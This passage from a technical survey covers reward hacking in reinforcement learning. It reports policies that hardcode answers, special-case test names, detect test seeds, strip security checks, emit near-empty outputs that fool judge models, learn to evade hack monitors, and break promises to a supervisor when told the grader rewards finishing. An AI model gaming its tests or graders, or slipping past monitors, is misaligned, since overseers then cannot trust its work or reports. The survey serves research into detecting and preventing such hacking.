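Those percentages are easy to misread, and the paper itself describes the 63% as the share of hacks that the model found. The score is in fact a macro F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged rollouts that are hacks) and recall (the share of hacks that get flagged), and the macro version averages the F1 for hacks with the F1 for honest rollouts. With 268 hacks and 249 honest rollouts, a judge that called everything honest would score

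½ × (0 + 2 × 249 ÷ (517 + 249)) ≈ 33%

and a judge that tossed a fair coin would score about 50%. If the isolated tests had a similar mix, a score of 45% suggests a judge that seldom flags anything. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved this way in isolation: every rollout it flagged was a hack, and it missed most of the hacks.

Comparing rollouts helped Opus 4.5 most, raising its score by 34 points in clusters of ten. But comparison helps less when hacks are common. The models got better at naming the type of hack as the share of honest rollouts in a cluster rose from 25% to 90%. This is a problem in training, where a successful hack spreads. Once all sixteen rollouts contain the n//2 program, the judge has no correct program in the group to compare them with.

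Judges did fairly well on mechanical hacks such as modified tests and hardcoded answers, but badly on hacks that depend on context, such as using leaked information or misusing a tool. People handled both kinds well. Deshpande and colleagues read 34 transcripts per model to find out why the judges failed. Judges often cleared a hack because the user in the conversation had accepted the result, or because the agent had openly described its shortcut. More generally, according to the study's lay summary, an agent's false assurances can sway the judge. The three best judges gave the same verdict on 90.9% of rollouts, so consulting a second one would seldom have changed the outcome.

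The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Contest programs are short, and a hardcoded answer is easy to see in a single file. Gabor and colleagues expect detection to be harder in larger codebases with less clear-cut goals, and they cite an earlier study in which judges did much worse on SWE-bench than on contest problems. Newer judges would presumably beat the January 2026 scores on TRACE, but newer policies may also write hacks that are harder to detect.

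Judges that approve tasks instead of rollouts also miss flaws. Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Longtail-SWE*, built coding tasks in 13 less common programming languages and repaired each task until three judge models had accepted it in turn, which took 4.2 rounds on average. They then selected 237 accepted tasks and collected 5,688 attempts at them from eight model configurations. When people and models reviewed the tasks again using those attempts, they corrected more tests and descriptions and dropped 35 tasks.

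### Attack and repair in a loop

Zeng and colleagues also automated the fixing of exploits. They first moved each verifier into a separate sandbox and copied over only the files the agent was required to produce. A fairly weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then tried to hack the verifier with access to its code. Whenever it succeeded, a fixer patched the verifier or shortened the list of files copied into the sandbox. A patch was accepted only if a reviewing model found no sign that it had changed the task, all the known honest solutions still passed, and a fresh model solved the task without hints. The attacker then tried to hack the patched version.

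The team had Claude Opus 5 attack 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, to test whether a weak model could protect a verifier from a strong model. The figures are shares of individual attempts.

| State of the verifier | Hacks by an attacker without the verifier's code | Hacks by an attacker with the code | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
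| After the move to a separate sandbox | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After the attack-and-repair loop | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The fall from 69.9% to 12.1% is the paper's best-looking result, but about two thirds of it came from the sandbox, before the loop started. Against an attacker who can read the verifier's code, the sandbox hardly helped, and nearly all the improvement came from the loop. That attacker still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts. A policy in training doesn't normally see the verifier's code, but it makes very many attempts and gets a score for each, so it probably falls somewhere between the two attackers.

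The hack rates in the table also depend partly on a model's judgment. An attempt counted as a hack only if a program recorded that it earned the reward and GPT-5.6-Sol then judged it a hack. If GPT-5.6-Sol mistook some of the subtler late hacks for honest work, the improvement would look larger than it was.

The gates protected honest solutions. Without them, the loop cut the informed attacker's success slightly further, to 57.5%, but the share of honest attempts that passed fell to 71.2%. A fixer can always stop hacks by making the verifier reject more. Replaying known solutions protected honest work more than the other two gates did, but it was not enough alone. In one task, a patch accepted all eleven known solutions but failed a new one because it had stopped copying a file that the new solution needed.

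### Rajan's audit of SWE-bench

Rajan used models as attacker, test writer and judge, and checked each by running code. The November 2026 version of the study starts with the first 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed subset of SWE-bench, and drops one whose reference solution failed in Rajan's setup. The remaining 49 all come from two Python projects, Astropy and Django. For each task the attacker received the bug report, the tests, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch with a warning not to submit it. It proposed up to three patches and rated its confidence in each, and Rajan ran those rated at least 7 out of 10.

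Claude Sonnet 4 produced 127 patches, and 25 of them, across 14 tasks, passed the tests. On three of those tasks, the only passing patches matched the reference apart from trivial rewording. The tests for the other 11 tasks (22.4%) accepted at least one patch that behaved differently from the reference. Some crude patches checked for a name from the test and handled only that case, or checked whether a test was calling them.

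Rajan then ran the same prompt three times on a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table shows the average of the three runs, with and without the excerpt from the reference.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Tasks where a passing patch differs from the reference | Tasks where it differs on a case the bug report states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 14 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 32 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
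| Sonnet 5.5, reference hidden | 24 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same throughout, so the 22.4% and 57.8% rates depend on the attackers as much as on SWE-bench. Over its three runs, Sonnet 5.5 found a passing patch that differed from the reference for 35 of the 49 tasks. A low rate from a weak attacker is little evidence of what a strong policy will find.

Hiding the reference made the attacker more likely to submit it. When Sonnet 5.5 could see the excerpt, it returned the reference in 6 of 141 passing patches, compared with the 28 of 91 mentioned earlier, when the reference was hidden. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the actual fix.

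The far-right column is the most cautious measure, because Rajan counts a task as hackable if any difference from the reference appears. A patch can differ from the reference on an input that the bug report doesn't cover, and then it is unclear which of the two is right. The 57.8% therefore includes many tasks where a maintainer might not mind the difference.

Rajan also checked whether the weak tests had affected the results of 134 public SWE-bench submissions. The submissions' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run than on other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of that gap exists because the hackable tasks are ones that a model can pass. When Rajan drew random sets of tasks matched on difficulty and on whether Sonnet 5.5 could pass them, 9% of the sets showed a gap at least as large. That share fell to 1.4% when Rajan used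 all three runs to choose the hackable tasks, so weak tests seem to raise scores somewhat.

### Repairs that did not repair

Rajan scored the sampled tasks for quality, based partly on the share of exploits that got through, and sent 11 tasks with middling scores to a repair loop. In the loop, Sonnet 4 writes a test that should fail on a given exploit. A program called the gate runs the test on the reference and discards the test if it fails. A judge then reads each surviving test and votes on whether it blocks the exploit. The loop counts a task as repaired when its quality score rises above 0.70.

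If a repair test for the median task expects 2 as the median of [1,2,3,4], it fails on the correct program, and the gate catches the mistake. If the test uses [1,2,2,3], it passes on both the correct program and the n//2 program, because both middle numbers are 2. The gate does not catch this.

That mistake was very common. Of the 105 tests that ran to a pass or a fail, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference. In an earlier run without the gate, the judge endorsed a test that expected a function that encodes HTML characters to decode them, and another that passed the same argument twice and crashed. Rajan lists six such endorsements. In two of them, the "exploit" was a copy of the reference, so no test could have passed on one and failed on the other.

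For the November version, Rajan also ran every judged test on its target exploit. These runs could settle 61 of the judge's verdicts that a test blocked an exploit, and 31 of those verdicts were right. The judge was right on 26 of 42 verdicts for tests that had been through the gate, and on 5 of 19 for the others. The gate thus helped a good deal, but the judge was still wrong on 38% of the gated verdicts, where the only remaining question was whether the exploit also passed the test. The judge reported seven hackable tasks as repaired, but only one of them had tests that blocked all its exploits.

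Other evidence suggests that models often write poor tests. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) runs a model-written test suite against several correct and several incorrect patches for the same bug. Rajan cites its finding that 9.21% of suites accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones. The benchmark leaves out bugs that models reproduce easily, so the figure for ordinary bugs is probably higher.

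A test can also be bad even if the reference passes it and the exploit fails it. Suppose a new test for the median task also checks the error message for an empty list, and the test writer copied that message from the reference. Every correct program with a different message now fails. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports this problem in SWE-ABS, a project that used models to strengthen the tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its developers inspected the results, found 53 tasks with new tests that depended on particular behavior of the reference patch, and revised or removed those tests.

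Checking against more than one known solution reduces this risk. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) works in the opposite direction, using a model to loosen tests that it flags as possibly too strict. A loosened version counts as valid only if at least one test still fails on the unfixed code, the reference solution passes every test, and all the collected patches that passed before still pass. Because weaker tests let more patches through even when the original tests were fair, the study also loosens tests on a control group of tasks to measure how much of the increase comes from loosening alone.

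### How execution overturned the first version

The first version of Rajan's study reported that 28.5% of the SWE-bench tasks accepted a wrong patch, and that the repair loop had upgraded 9 of 11 broken tasks. It also reported that public models passed the flagged tasks about 14 points more often than the rest, but none of the three figures fully held up in later checks.

The 28.5% counts all 14 tasks with a passing patch, including three false flags where the patch was the reference. Rajan described the figure as a minimum, since a better attacker might find more. Sonnet 5.5 did find more, so the figure is correct as a minimum for SWE-bench but too high as a count of what Sonnet 4 found. Without the three false flags, the gap in the public models' scores shrank from 14.1 points to 7.6, and a quarter of the random sets of tasks with the same mix of difficulty showed a gap that large.

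The number of repaired tasks fell in stages. At first the loop had no gate, and the judge's verdicts upgraded 10 of 11 tasks. Rajan reran eight of the endorsed tests, found bugs in six, and added the gate. With the gate and without retries, 3 of 11 tasks would have qualified, and retries raised the number to 9. Each retry gave the test writer another chance to produce either a good test or a bad one that the judge would approve. The first version presented the 9 as a sign that the problem was under control. Checking the other half of the judge's claim, that the exploit fails the test, reduced the count of true repairs to one.

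Papers that cited the first version still contain its numbers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, from July 2026, reports that 25% to 28.5% of audited tasks accept a wrong solution. The 25% comes from R2E-Gym, a second collection of coding tasks, where the attacker had a passing patch on 4 of 16 usable tasks. The November version changes the count to "between 2 and 4", because on two of the four tasks every passing patch followed the same strategy as the reference.

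### Where execution stops

Finally, Rajan applied the method to data that had already trained a model. SWE-smith is a collection of tasks that its developers made by inserting bugs into working projects. They trained a coding model on 5,016 rollouts whose patches had passed the tests, so the tests served as the reward. Rajan took patches whose text differed from the reference, one per task in 12 of the 123 projects, and ran each one beside the reference on inputs that a model had chosen. This gave a clear result for 873 patches. Of these, 530 behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 169 (19.4%) differed on a case that the bug report describes.

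Execution shows that those 169 patches behave differently, but a difference may not be an error. The n//2 program's answer of 3, for example, is wrong under one definition of the median and correct under another. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed all 169 patches under a written rubric, with access to the bug report, both patches and the outputs. It classed 60 as wrong fixes, 91 as harmless and 18 as unclear. The 60 wrong fixes are 6.9% of the 873.

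Rajan let this review dismiss differences that execution had found but not add new ones, so the count cannot exceed 169 even if the reviewer makes mistakes. A wrong fix that happened to match the reference on every input the scripts tried would not be counted. A second review by Sonnet 5.5, which did not see the first one's verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 cases that the first had called wrong and called another 32 wrong. The rate is 6.4% counting only cases that both reviews called wrong, and 10.5% counting cases that at least one did. A third reviewer, another copy of Opus 5.5, looked at 40 random cases and agreed with the first on 90% of them. All three reviewers are Claude models, as is the model that wrote the scripts, and no person labeled any of the cases.

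Some of the fixes are clearly wrong. One patch detected the random seeds that the tests use and looked up its answers in a table, and another removed security checks from a login service. The harmless cases are harder to judge. In 15 of them, the patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference did, so treating the reference as correct would have penalized the better patch. In a sample of 485 R2E-Gym rollouts, 16.7% differed from the reference on a described case, and the first review judged 5.4% to be wrong fixes.

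When people set the rules for such decisions, a large share of the apparent errors also turned out not to be errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined 2,821 programs that earned a reward from a small test suite but failed a larger one. Under written rules that people had adjudicated, about 48% were certainly wrong code. The rest include programs that failed because of quirks in the larger suite.

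The SWE-Gym audit has the same limit. Its executions prove that the tests reject a witness patch, but showing that the tests are unfair also requires showing that the witness is a reasonable solution. The model family that wrote the witness makes that judgment, and both families make it when they disagree. Afterward, they still disagreed about 128 of the 1,091 tasks. In Rajan's study, 169 written verdicts are available on request, few enough for a person who knows the projects to read them all.

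## When the reward is itself a model's verdict

When a judge model supplies the reward, its mistakes change the policy rather than just distorting a count in an audit. GRPO makes approved outputs more frequent, including wrong ones, so the next group of rollouts contains more of whatever produced the mistaken approvals.

### The signal factor J

Suppose a verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Wrong answers then earn an average reward equal to the false positive rate, and correct answers earn 1 minus the false negative rate. The difference between the two averages is the signal factor:

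J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate)

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that tosses a coin has a J of 0. A negative J means that the verifier favors wrong answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the same result as a straight line:

average reward = (false positive rate) + J × (true reward)

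The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels the first term because that term is the same for every rollout, and J scales what remains.

Gupta and Joshi report the error rates that Cai and colleagues found for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Verifier | False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Average reward, correct answers | Average reward, wrong answers |
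|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0 |
| LLM verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 | 0.838 | 0.336 |

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) shows that the gap in average advantage between correct and wrong answers is then J divided by that deviation. If half the answers in a large group are correct, this gap is 2.0 for a perfect verifier, 1.80 for the rule checker and 1.02 for the LLM verifier. The LLM verifier pushes the policy toward correct answers a little over half as strongly as the rule checker does.

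Rad and colleagues then follow p, the share of wrong answers, through training:

change in p = −(learning rate) × (J ÷ standard deviation) × p² × (1 − p)²

Only J can be negative here, so its sign decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers eventually die out, whether J is 0.9 or 0.1. At zero the policy drifts, and below zero wrong answers take over. The policy doesn't change if p is exactly 1, because it never answers correctly and the algorithm has no success to reinforce. In an experiment that flipped rewards at random while a small model learned to write Python, accuracy on fresh problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

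### Random errors

Some policies learn well despite many random errors in the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without the flips. When the rewards for 50% of the questions were flipped, which makes J zero, the policy learned nothing.

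J does not explain everything even here. In the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the rewards flipped, although at a J of 0.4 it should only have learned more slowly. The mix of errors matters too. When Rad and colleagues held J at 0.3, accuracy ended at 16.0% with mostly false negatives and 14.6% with mostly false positives, against 20.8% with clean rewards. A policy that learns more slowly also ends up worse if training stops on schedule. Another study fixed the length of training and penalized the policy for moving away from its starting point, and there random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

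If an auditor knows both error rates, the trainer can correct for them. Cai and colleagues subtract the false positive rate from the observed reward and divide by J. With the LLM verifier above, an approval then counts as 1.32 and a rejection as −0.67, which average to 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. GRPO's normalization within each group would undo this rescaling, so they apply the correction after that step.

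They also offer a version that needs only the false negative rate. It raised accuracy from 20.4 to 31.2 when a checker rejected correct answers in certain formats. With real verifiers, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule checker. But according to Gupta and Joshi, it failed when the answer key contained the policy's own typical mistakes, even when given the true error rates, and nobody has tested either version against an error that the policy can learn to trigger.

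### Errors that the policy can trigger

J is a poor guide to such errors because the false positive rate changes as the policy learns. In the median group, the false positive rate was 0.5 and the false negative rate 0, so J was 0.5, almost the same as for the LLM verifier on MATH-500. Once training has removed the crashing programs, the false positive rate is 1 and J is 0. The n//2 program did not die out, contrary to the prediction based on the positive J at the start.

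*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested this by planting errors in the verifier. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, so the researchers could compute the right answer and track the policy's true accuracy. They trained two small models for 500 steps, with difficulty set so that training with a clean verifier raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. Random errors slowed learning. A verifier that rejected correct answers in a common format also slowed it, since the policy learned to avoid that format.

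Planted false positives did more damage. One verifier also accepted answers that were close to the right one. Within about 50 steps, nearly all the policy's wrong answers were close enough to pass, and progress stalled because almost every rollout got the same reward. Another accepted any output that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

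The two words led to different results because the policy behaved differently when it used each one. It put "Certainly" in front of otherwise normal working. To produce "python", it wrote code it could not run and made up the output. The researchers measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger, the average advantage that outputs containing it would have under a perfect verifier. They trained separate policies on many three-token triggers and compared the results.

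- A common trigger with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, since the reward reinforced a habit that produces wrong answers.
- A common trigger with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau. So did a rare one, because the trigger spread along with the correct answers it accompanied.
- A rare trigger with a negative conditional advantage usually faded before it did any harm.

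The researchers could not have used the error rate before training to predict which of these would occur. They showed this most directly by halving the range of near-miss answers that the verifier accepted, so that it allowed errors only above the right answer or only below it. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start and therefore had a higher J. It still trained a worse policy, apparently because it pushed the policy to err consistently in one direction.

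### Judges that approve near-empty answers

Language models used as judges have errors of this kind even when nobody has planted them. Gupta and Joshi report on a study that gave judges single symbols and stock opening phrases in place of answers. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these substitutes, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, 6.0%. A policy trained against a susceptible judge ended up giving the same empty opening in 94.26% of its outputs.

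Luck also affects whether training collapses. In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, though all used the same judge, which gave only yes-or-no verdicts. The collapsed policies mostly settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps. With a single run, the researchers would have had an even chance of concluding that the judge was safe.

The researchers then trained the judge on the inputs that had fooled it. False positives per run fell from an average of 655 to 42, and none of the runs that had collapsed did so again. But when the researchers searched for new inputs, they found some that fooled the retrained judge between 8.75% and 31% of the time. A stronger policy might find such inputs too.

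### Rules and models as verifiers in mathematics

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared both kinds of verifier before and during training. They collected 8,000 answers to problems from four datasets and had GPT-4o label each as right or wrong. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 1,000 examples.

Rule checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In this comparison, they did so more often as the policy got stronger, because stronger models solve problems with longer answers in less predictable forms. So a rule checker that works well early in a project can hold back its later stages.

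Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid verifier, which applies the rules first and passes only the answers they reject to a small language model. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, then tested the trained model on six mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone, and training took 25.7% longer. On general science questions, where the rules accepted only 47% of the correct answers, the hybrid's lead grew to 3.6 points.

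Next, they fine-tuned the small model on labeled verdicts to improve it. On answers that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73, so it would have looked better in any test run before policy training. During policy training, the reward jumped after about 450 iterations while GPT-4o's scores for the same outputs fell. The policy had learned to submit a single character or a long stretch of gibberish. The policy's best checkpoint reached only 55.6%, and accuracy later collapsed.

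A verifier called xVerify held up much better. It is discriminative, which here means it returns a verdict directly, while a generative verifier writes out its reasoning first. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, and accuracy kept rising to the end. Huang and colleagues also tested many verifiers on 13 kinds of fake answer. For six representative kinds, xVerify accepted at most 1.1% of the fakes, while the fine-tuned generative verifier accepted between 10.6% and 35.0%. The researchers suggest that a written chain of reasoning gives a misleading answer more opportunity to steer the verdict. This can't be the whole explanation, since the judge that collapsed in five runs out of ten also gave only yes-or-no verdicts. xVerify's fine-tuning specifically for checking answers may matter as much as its short output.

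Tests with fake answers did not reliably predict whether the policy would exploit the judge in training either. The original small model accepted 23.6% of the near-empty fakes, yet the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy was too weak to find the loophole. Test results also vary widely between studies. Qwen2.5-72B accepted about 1% of the fakes here and 66.8% in the study Gupta and Joshi describe, presumably because the attacks and the judge's instructions differed.

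### What judges make possible

Despite these failures, a good enough judge can train a policy well. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at least 92% accurate improved a policy, while those at 81% or below left it worse than it started. Measuring a judge's accuracy before training is still useful for ruling out bad judges.

A verifier can also use a model only for the parts of a task that need one. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark in which an assistant operates simulated phone apps, and compared two verifiers on 450 attempts that people had labeled. An LLM judge that assessed whole attempts had a precision of 0.53, so nearly half the attempts it passed were failures. The other verifier applied exact rules to details such as identifiers, timing and the order of actions, and used a model only to check free text such as the wording of a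 message. Its precision was 0.99. The published agreement, precision and recall imply that J was about 0.5 for the judge alone and about 0.95 for the combination.

Rubrics extend this approach to work that has no fixed answer, and training on them can succeed. One such run raised Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, from 42.8 to 47.4. However, an accurate judge cannot fix a rubric that has the wrong criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found, as Gupta and Joshi report, that a weak judge's errors on medical criteria implied a J of about 0.83. Yet during training with that judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such growth with a strong judge, but when other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

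### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary rubric-based training, researchers can't easily tell whether a rising score reflects better answers or a flaw in the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used an environment called CHERRL to separate the two. One judge scores each answer against the rubric. A second judge checks only for a planted feature, such as self-praise, and adds 0.5 to the reward when it finds it. The policy receives only the total, but the researchers can track both parts.

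Wang and colleagues planted four features in each of two task sets, instruction following and medical questions, and trained Qwen3-4B on all eight combinations. The policy exploited the planted feature in six. They date the start of hacking to the first step at which the two rewards have clearly separated and the feature has become common among high-scoring answers.

| Planted feature | Tasks | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
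|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | Medical | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Medical | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| A particular format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appears in good answers and in poor ones, and a ratio above 1 means it is more common in good ones. Features with a higher ratio were usually found earlier, probably because training on the rubric already made them more common. This matches the results for planted trigger words, although six runs of one small model are too few to establish a general rule. In the two runs without hacking, the feature was rare in answers of that kind, and longer training might still have uncovered it.

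After training with the self-praise bonus, the policy's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses an LLM judge, some of the hacked models lost little or nothing. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge favors some of the same features, in which case a general score could not be relied on to detect the hacking.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that audits the training log. It is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut that might explain the change, counts how often it appears with a short program, and narrows down when it took hold. The best version found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking took hold were off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that read each response separately missed the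 hacking in three runs, since a phrase of blessing looks harmless unless you can see that most answers contain it. Every run in the test contained a hack, so the test does not measure how often the agent would flag a clean run.

### Penalizing the hacks that a monitor finds

A trainer who can detect hacks will want to penalize them, as Reflection AI did by giving them zero reward. Suppose passing the tests earns a reward of 1, and a monitor catches 90% of hacks and never flags honest work. A hack that always passes the tests then earns 0.10 on average. If the policy can solve a problem honestly only 5% of the time, hacking still earns twice as much as an honest attempt. If it can solve the problem half the time, an honest attempt earns five times as much as hacking. The policy can also learn to exploit the monitor's misses, as it can a judge's false positives. If the missed 10% share some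 feature, the policy can learn to produce hacks with that feature, and the monitor will catch fewer and fewer.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, an ICML 2026 paper, found that adding easier problems could reduce hacking, but that policies learned to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting their systematic flaws. Giving the policy more information to learn from made monitors better at suppressing hacking, but the policy also evaded them more often. Monitors designed using these findings reduced hacking in two other settings to well below the level that simpler designs achieved. Penalties can therefore work, but a fall in detected hacks is weak evidence that they have, because detections also fall when the policy learns to evade the monitor.

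### Policies that act on what the grader rewards

In the experiments above, the policy could stumble on a trigger and repeat it because it was rewarded, without representing the judge. A capable model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related risks. Reward-seeking is hard to observe, because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

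The researchers therefore created disagreements between the two. They fine-tuned copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then got a programming task that it could finish only with a certain editing tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use.

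This test used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The same pattern appeared with harmless choices of coding style. Across 14 coding tests, later versions more strongly favored the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership, or over the requirements of European law. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so it is unlikely that later versions simply absorbed the documents better.

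Training a model to hack had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a way that taught it to cheat by editing test files. When Højmark and colleagues changed which coding style the grader supposedly preferred, use of that style shifted by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the hacking model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 points to 15.

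The evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have side effects. Both sets of documents made the early version of o3 break promises less often than before, perhaps because they all discuss honesty. Højmark and colleagues add that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because the model might not have learned what the documents say.

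If the finding holds more widely, auditors cannot rely on reading rollouts alone. A policy could produce good work under the current grader and behave differently once something suggested that the grader rewarded something else. To detect this, an auditor would have to vary the apparent grader, as this experiment did.

### Measuring the judge while training runs

A judge's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of its robustness during training. The fine-tuned verifier that scored better beforehand failed in training, and the verifier that accepted fewer near misses trained the worse policy. Gupta and Joshi collect further cases. One reward model withstood deliberate attacks but failed against a policy trained against it. A verifier was a far more accurate classifier than the rules, but added only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward. Outside training, a verifier without an answer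 key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and small models, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model, so the size of the problem elsewhere is uncertain.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training, and recording a more trustworthy score alongside the reward. Huang and colleagues caught their failing verifier by finding a gap between the two scores. An auditor could make this comparison at intervals during training, using occasional trusted checks, and look for the point where the reward rises but the other score does not.

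However, the more trustworthy score often comes from another language model, which a policy may also fool. Gupta and Joshi describe a creative-writing study in which the researchers replaced a weak judge with one that reasons before it answers. The policy then learned to write in ways that also deceived the stronger reference model, which gave the policy a win rate of 89.6% on a public benchmark.

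## The regress: who checks the model that checks

In the creative-writing study just described, the researchers used a stronger model to check the judge, and the policy learned to deceive both. They could have added a third model, but the policy might have learned to deceive that one too. The general argument behind this doubt has three premises.

- A judge's verdict is evidence only if there is reason to think the judge reliable.
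- Only another judge can supply that reason.
- No judge can vouch for itself.

If all three are true, asking why we should believe a verdict starts a regress, in which every judge needs another judge to check it. The regress can go on forever, return to an earlier judge, or stop at a judge that people accept without a reason. None of these seems to give the original verdict any support.

### An old problem about reasons

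Philosophers call this the regress problem and its three outcomes Agrippa's trilemma, after an ancient Greek skeptic. Klein's *Infinitism* describes the same regress for beliefs, in which someone gives a reason for a belief, then a reason for that reason, and so on. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the skeptical conclusion depends on the principle that only beliefs based on reasons can justify other beliefs.

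The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* describes three theories that try to answer the skeptic. They agree that justification needs a chain of reasons with the right structure, but disagree about what that structure is. Each theory has a counterpart in auditing.

| Theory | Shape of the chain | Counterpart in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Foundationalism | Finite, with no repeats | The chain ends in a trusted check, one that people accept without asking a further model |
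| Coherentism | Finite, with repeats | Several judges support one another's verdicts |
| Infinitism | Endless, with no repeats | Every judge has a further judge behind it |

Infinitism looks hopeless for auditors, who cannot run endlessly many judges. But infinitists think endless chains are less troublesome than they seem, as *The Regress Problem* explains, and a small calculation supports them. Suppose a verdict is right 95% of the time if the judge behind it is sound and 50% of the time if it isn't. Suppose the same figures apply to the next judge's verdict that this judge is sound, and so on up the chain. Then at every level

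chance that a verdict is right = 0.50 + 0.45 × (chance that the next verdict up is right)

Each level multiplies the influence of everything above it by 0.45. Changing the verdict five levels up from certainly wrong to certainly right therefore changes the probability that the first verdict is right by less than two percentage points. That probability is about 91%, however reliable the last verdict in the chain is.

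The auditor therefore needs the 95% and the 50%, but does not need to reach the end of the chain. Somebody has to measure those numbers by comparing verdicts with known answers, because no judge in the chain can supply them just by issuing more verdicts.

### Testing the premises

Approvals need a reliable judge, and so do objections that the auditor can't confirm by running a program. Even then, the judge does not always have to be very accurate, since a policy can learn from a judge that makes many errors if those errors are random.

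No judge can establish its own reliability, but contradictory verdicts on the same question can show that it is unreliable, as GPT-4.1's did when Yorke reran the same comparison. The two verdicts cannot both be right, so no second judge is needed to detect the problem.

An auditor can measure a judge's reliability without using another judge, by giving the judge cases with known answers and counting its mistakes. The answers may be known because a program computed them, a specialist worked them out, or the auditor planted an error.

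The answer key also has to be checked, since programs have bugs and specialists make mistakes, but this is a much smaller job. Someone has to get a few hundred cases right, whereas the judge has to handle 25,000 rollouts in every update. A more serious problem is that a judge's accuracy on known cases is weak evidence of its accuracy on different kinds of cases. A policy in training keeps producing new kinds of output, so an auditor has to keep measuring the judge on recent outputs.

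### Is a model judging models circular by construction?

In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) go further than the regress argument. They claim that a language model used as a judge gives circular support in most current systems, and that a better model would not help.

Romanchuk and Bondar write about agents, programs in which a language model calls tools and acts on the results. Many agents record whatever a tool returns as an observation. A database query and a second language model packaged as an "expert" tool then get the same standing, although the query returns a fact about the world and the expert only produces another claim. Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering. A weakly supported claim passes through a trusted interface and then looks well supported, although no new evidence has been added.

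Their theorem makes three assumptions about such a program:

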